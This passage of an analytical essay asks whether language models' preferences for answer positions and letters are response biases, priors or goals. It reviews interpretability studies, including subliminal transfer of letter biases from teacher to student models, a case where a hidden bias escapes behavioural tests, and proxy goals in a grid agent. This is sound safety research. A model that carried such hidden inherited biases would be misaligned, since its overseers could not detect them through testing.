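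The test can't rule out a small effect. The judges declared more than half of the 8,400 main comparisons a tie, and the upper end of the margin is consistent with an advantage of a few points. Writing better is also only one way a model could act on a preference. Zhou and Ackerman cite an earlier study by Slama and others in which models' preferences matched their advice about donations and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. A model might press a button to get an outcome it prefers without writing a better essay to get it.

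Zhou and Ackerman did not use position as an incentive, so their result bears on it only indirectly. They presented every pair of outcomes in both orders so that a preference for A would not distort the values. Most of the position preferences described so far affect the choice when the options are close, but not when one is clearly better. If a model won't work harder to save many lives instead of a few, it seems unlikely to work harder to have its answer listed first.

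That argument assumes that a preference which decides more choices would also be more motivating, but it may not be. A habit can decide many choices without motivating anything, and in principle a model could have a narrow drive that rarely shows up in forced choices. Zhou and Ackerman's result is better evidence against an inference in the argument for goals, that a model which consistently chooses A will act to get A. Their models' preferences were also consistent but didn't work as incentives.

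A direct test would offer the position itself as the prize, as the locked form described earlier does.

### Shops and robot arms

The shopping agent described earlier favoured the first-listed option, but it was choosing from a list that the experimenters had arranged. A different test could make the favoured position take some effort to reach. Suppose the shop opens on the third page of its results, and the agent has been told that the products are in random order. An agent whose output leans towards the first item it sees will tend to buy the first product on page three. An agent whose goal is to buy the product at the top of the whole list will go back to page one, and if the "back" button doesn't work, it will try another route, such as the search box. Researchers would also need to check how often the same agent looks for the last page, since it might just be searching thoroughly.

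A robot's favoured position can be a physical place, as the mouse's was. Suppose a robot arm has learned to pick up a bowl that always stood to the left of a plate. When someone moves the bowl to the right, the arm still reaches left and closes its gripper on nothing. The arm may only be repeating the movement it learned, even though it looks like the mouse in its empty corner. Researchers could test this by starting the arm from an unfamiliar position or putting a box in its way. If the arm repeats the old movement, it will close its gripper somewhere else or hit the box. If it goes round the box and still ends up to the left of the plate, it is adapting its actions to reach that place.

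Even then, the adaptation might not come from the learned model. If the model outputs only a target location and ordinary control software works out how to move the joints, the arm will reach the old spot from any starting point even though the model only repeats one set of coordinates, much as a language model might print the letter A. The box is a better test, provided the model, not the control software, has to find the way round it.

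## What has been found inside the networks

Two models can make the same choices for different reasons, so researchers have also studied the computations behind the choices. A response bias should appear late in the network, as a push towards an output such as the letter A that is about the same for every question. An answer prior should appear earlier, as an expectation about where the right answer is, which changes as the network processes the options. A goal should appear as a representation of a destination. If researchers edited that representation, the model should take whatever actions led to the new destination, much as the maze-solving mouse headed for a new spot after researchers edited a single activation.

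A bias's depth in the network is only a clue to whether it is a goal or an expectation, though. Anything that affects an answer has to reach the last layers, so a signal there could have started as either. A network could also store a simple expectation, such as "C is usually right", near the output, because it uses that expectation only when it prints a letter.

### How GPT-2 came to answer A

The most direct evidence of a late push comes from *Anchored Answers* (Li and Gao, 2024), which studied GPT-2, a family of models from 2019 whose largest member has only 1.5 billion parameters. The right answer to the test questions was never A, but GPT2-Large still answered A on 98% to 100% of the questions in each of five test sets, while GPT2-Small did so on 32% to 63%.

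They looked for the source of the bias toward A with a technique called the logit lens. Each layer of a transformer adds a vector to a running total for each token in the input. After the last layer, the network scores every token in its vocabulary by comparing that token's stored vector with the running total for the final input token. The logit lens makes the same comparison with one layer's contribution alone, which shows how far that layer favours A over the right letter.

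In each model, the bias towards A came mainly from a few later layers, such as the tenth of 12 in GPT2-Small and the 35th of 36 in GPT2-Large. The last layer or two favoured the correct letter, but not by enough to cancel the bias.

Besides attention, each layer has a part called an MLP, which holds thousands of fixed vectors and adds them in amounts that depend on the input. Li and Gao traced much of the push towards "A" to a handful of these vectors. One in GPT2-Large favoured the tokens "A", "An" and "Aires", and one in GPT2-Medium favoured "a", "an", "another" and "something". These vectors probably help the model write ordinary English, where "a" is a very common word. The push therefore looks much more like a response bias than an expectation about quiz answers, let alone a goal.

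The lean also persisted when the researchers built questions out of random characters or words, most clearly in the two largest models, so it doesn't depend on sensible content. An answer prior would persist on such questions too, because nonsense contains no evidence against it.

Li and Gao then edited single vectors, subtracting the output vector for A and adding eight times the output vector for another letter. Accuracy rose to 100% in several cases, even on science exam questions. Removing a bias seems unlikely to explain this, because a weak model that stopped favouring A would still have to know the answers. The added letter appears in the formula as "B/C/D/E", which elsewhere in the paper stands for the correct letter. If the edit used each question's correct letter, it also gave the model the answer. The experiment still shows that these vectors can control which letter GPT-2 prints.

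### A record of where each word is

A different mechanism causes models to use some parts of a long text more than others. In *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave models a list of 50 key-value pairs and asked for the value that went with one key. Mistral-7B did worst when that pair was in the middle of the list.

The causal mask leaves a trace of each token's position in its activations. When the researchers averaged a model's activations over 2,000 random strings, they found channels whose values rose or fell steadily from the start of the text to the end. To test whether such traces mattered, they changed the mask in layers 2 to 8 of Mistral-7B so that the tokens of the needed pair could not attend to anything before the pair. This should make the pair's activations resemble those of a pair at the start of the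 text. Attention to the pair increased in layers 15 to 20, which the researchers had not altered, and a pair in the middle received almost as much as one at the beginning.

Shrinking or reversing one positional channel, but only where it affected the last token's attention, improved performance on long-text tests by up to 15.2%.

The channel records where a token is, not where the right answer is likely to be or what position the model is trying to reach. An agent that pursued a position would need such a record, but the record alone doesn't show that the model has such a goal. The result supports treating the long-text effect as uneven access to information.

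### Choosing an option and naming its letter

According to *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a model answers a multiple-choice question in two stages. It first selects an option by its content, then finds the matching letter. This suggests a way to find out where in the process a letter preference enters.

Suppose a judge answers A whichever way two options are ordered. Its activations might show that it selected the same option both times and printed the wrong letter once. The preference would then have entered when the judge named its choice, as a response bias would. If the selected option changed with the order, the preference must have acted earlier, and an answer prior, a goal or uneven reading would fit better. The researchers did not test position bias, which they leave to later work. They also warn that a probe can pick up something that merely accompanies the choice.

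*Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) took a similar approach to another bias, applying the logit lens to a vision-language model that tended to prefer long wrong options to short right ones. Across 200 questions, the early layers showed no consistent preference for length. The middle layers began to favour the long option at layer 14, and the model typically settled on its answer by layer 24. The researchers conclude that the bias is a learned prior and not a by-product of the final step. The timing is evidence against a final-step origin, but it doesn't show that the model expects long answers to be right, because a heuristic such as "the longer option looks more careful" could also act in the middle layers.

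In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied how models respond to hints such as "I think the answer is B". They examined attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. Some heads, which they call readers, attend mostly to the hinted letter. Others, which they call writers, have a large effect on the answer but usually attend elsewhere.

To test the heads, the researchers ran the model with a misleading hint but reset a few heads to the outputs they gave without the hint. In three models, resetting eight heads restored the right answer in 69% to 92% of the cases where the hint had changed it. Resetting random sets of eight heads restored it in at most 8%. The same heads handled four kinds of hint, including a fake earlier answer and an irrelevant fact about the wrong option.

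These heads already existed in models that had only learned to predict text. Most of those models followed hints in plain text but rarely answered correctly in a chat format, with or without a hint. After fine-tuning on about 200 ordinary assistant examples without hints, one of them followed hints in chat about as often as a fully fine-tuned assistant. A final stage of reinforcement learning strengthened the effect of hints in 12 of 13 comparisons, so reward can strengthen an existing tendency towards a letter.

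This is a circuit for following a hint, and Gupta and colleagues did not test whether it also carries a standing preference for A when the prompt contains no hint. Their results also don't show whether the heads pass on evidence that B is right, as an answer prior would require, or just copy the letter into the answer.

### Letter preferences passed from teacher to student

A model can also pick up a letter preference from text that never mentions it. In *subliminal learning*, a student model trained on a teacher's output acquires the teacher's preferences, even when the output is unrelated to them. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* gives the example of a teacher that prefers owls but writes only lists of numbers. A student trained on those lists comes to prefer owls too.

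In 2026, *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* extended this to preferences for answer letters. The preference passed to the student in seven of the eight models tested, but the size of the effect varied widely. The student's preference for the target letter rose by anywhere from less than 0.2 percentage points, or fewer than two answers in a thousand, to roughly 10 points.

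The researchers studied Qwen2.5-7B in most detail. At some points in a text, teacher models with different biases would produce different next tokens. When the researchers left those tokens out of the training signal, the shift fell to about a quarter of its size, which was within the noise. The geometry of the model's tokens also helped predict which letter preferences would transfer most strongly. Tokens can be "entangled", meaning that making one more likely also makes another more likely, so a letter preference can be passed on through text about something else.

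This is a third way for a letter preference to arise without reward for choosing the letter, besides the network's design and the frequencies in its training text. The student learns by imitation, so the letter never went together with reward in its own training. (A teacher that really pursued a letter might conceivably pass on the pursuit as well, but nothing in the result calls for that explanation.)

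In Qwen2.5-7B, the preference corresponded to a direction in the activations of the late layers, and moving the activations along that direction changed which letter the model chose. We would expect a response bias to appear in late layers, but any kind of preference could pass through them before affecting the output.

The other models differed, and the study sorts the results into five patterns. In the oddest case, Phi-3-medium had a clear representation of the bias that the researchers could control, but the bias did not show in the letters it chose. The study concludes that behavioural tests can't guarantee that a student model is free of its teacher's biases.

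Reading Phi-3-medium's representation as a hidden goal would be a mistake. The representation may bias the model too weakly to change its most likely answer, in which case the effect would show up in the log-odds of the answer letters. Or the network may not use it when answering, which would make it neither a goal nor a bias in any practical sense.

### What a steerable direction proves

A direction that steers a model towards A sounds like the discovery of a preference for A, but a model with no such preference has one too. Let *h* be the vector for the last token after the final layer, and let *u* be the output vector for A minus the output vector for B. Leaving out a rescaling step,

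log-odds of A over B = *u* · *h*

If researchers add a multiple *α* of some direction *v* to *h*, the log-odds become

*u* · *h* + *α*(*u* · *v*)

Any direction for which *u* · *v* is positive will therefore steer the model towards A. The direction *u* itself always works, and it exists in every model that can print both letters. If the added term is 2.2, even odds become 9 to 1.

Researchers usually compare their chosen direction with random ones of the same size. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to *u*, so it has little effect. If the chosen direction has a larger effect, it is connected to the output, but the comparison doesn't show whether it stands for an expectation, a tilt or a goal.

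The result for Qwen2.5-7B is somewhat more informative than this, because it locates a preference the model had acquired. To find out what kind of preference it is, researchers could steer along the same direction while asking the model for the *worse* answer. Steering should then turn the model away from A if the direction represents an expectation that A is the better answer, but not if it simply pushes the model towards the letter.

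Steering earlier in the network, before the model has to output a letter, can be more informative. In the quiz-writing experiment, where steering moved some correct answers from A to B, *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* got the best results in layers 11 to 15, at the second-last token of the question. The model had not yet written any options, so the steering can't have worked by directly making a particular letter more likely as the next token. Steering at the last token worked less well, perhaps because that token is usually a question mark.

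*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) describes a direction that acts like a value attached to an option, not a push towards a letter. The researchers had a model choose between two tasks, adding this "preference vector" to the words describing one task and subtracting it from the words describing the other. They ran each pair in both orders and pooled the results, so a push towards one slot would have cancelled out. The vector still controlled which task the model chose, even when one task was harmful and the other was not.

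The counterpart for position would be a vector of this kind that the network itself attaches to whatever comes first. That vector could still represent "this is probably the better answer" instead of "this is the one to get chosen", so researchers would need to combine it with evidence that the order was random.

Experiments on other biases also show that internal explanations can easily be wrong. In *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, Alam (2026) examined a method that scores attention heads for social bias. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the scores correlated at −0.95 with a map of which heads responded to reply length, which suggested that the method was measuring length. Alam then prompted the model directly for long or short replies. Among the short replies, length explained only 1% of the variation in the scores, while across all replies the choice of prompt explained 64%. Switching off the supposed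 bias heads did not make the model fairer.

Multiple-choice prompts carry a similar risk, because their layout and letters vary together. Alam cites a 2024 study by Tan and others in which the effects of steering vectors varied widely across inputs, and much of the variation came from the answer's position and the particular token. So a vector that researchers extract for another trait may partly be a vector for the letter A or B.

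### What a represented destination looks like

For comparison, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied a language model that had been given an explicit goal. They gave GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a small grid and asked it to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible, choosing one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares.

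The researchers trained probes to reconstruct the map from the model's activations. Given the activations and a square's coordinates, each probe predicted whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. A small neural network was about 70% accurate, while a simpler linear probe was 39% accurate on 11 by 11 grids. The probe correctly labelled the true goal square in 83% to 99% of cases, depending on grid size, but it often labelled neighbouring squares as the goal too. The square it rated most likely to be the goal was on average less than two steps from the true goal, even on the largest grids.

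A second kind of probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. It got the next move right 41.5% of the time using activations from before the model reasoned and 66.5% using activations from afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. Using the earlier activations, it predicted the next five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is an easy baseline to beat here, since paths through a grid often continue in a straight line. The map probe's accuracy, by contrast, fell from 75% to 60% after reasoning.

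If the model acts on the decoded map, its mistakes should make sense on that map. The table compares the model's moves with the best moves on the real grid and on the decoded one. The last column gives the share of moves that were wrong on the real grid but right on the decoded one.

| Grid size | Best on the real grid | Best on the decoded grid | Mistakes that fit the decoded grid |
|---|---|---|---|
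| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

Arghal and colleagues take the last column as evidence that many mistakes came from an imprecise map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. That is plausible, but the real grid predicts the model's moves at least as well as the decoded one at every size. Two of the four moves are often equally good in an open grid, so some mistakes would fit a slightly wrong map by chance. The decoded maps accounted for more of the moves when the researchers allowed several candidate squares for the agent and the goal, but extra candidates make almost any move easier to justify.

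The causal evidence is the weakest. The researchers copied activations into the model from a grid where the agent or the goal was elsewhere. Copying a single layer changed none of 456 moves. Copying all the layers always changed the move, but that comes close to showing the model the other grid. So the researchers could read the destination, but could not change it with the kind of narrow edit that had worked in the maze network.

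The agent took different moves on different grids to reach the goal, and when a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and got through in every run. When the key was useless, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. This tendency to go for keys looks more like a proxy goal than any letter preference does, since reaching a key takes different moves on different grids, but the key could also have been a mere distraction.

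The agent showed no sign of favouring any location, as mirroring or rotating the grids made no significant difference to its performance. But if the goal was equally likely to lie in any direction, a bias towards the right would help on some grids and hurt on as many others, so average performance would not reveal it.

No study of answer positions has found a comparable target. The quiz-writing experiment comes closest, but a fixed template could explain its results. The lack of such a finding is only modest evidence against the proxy-goal interpretation, because in most of these studies the model only had to print a letter.
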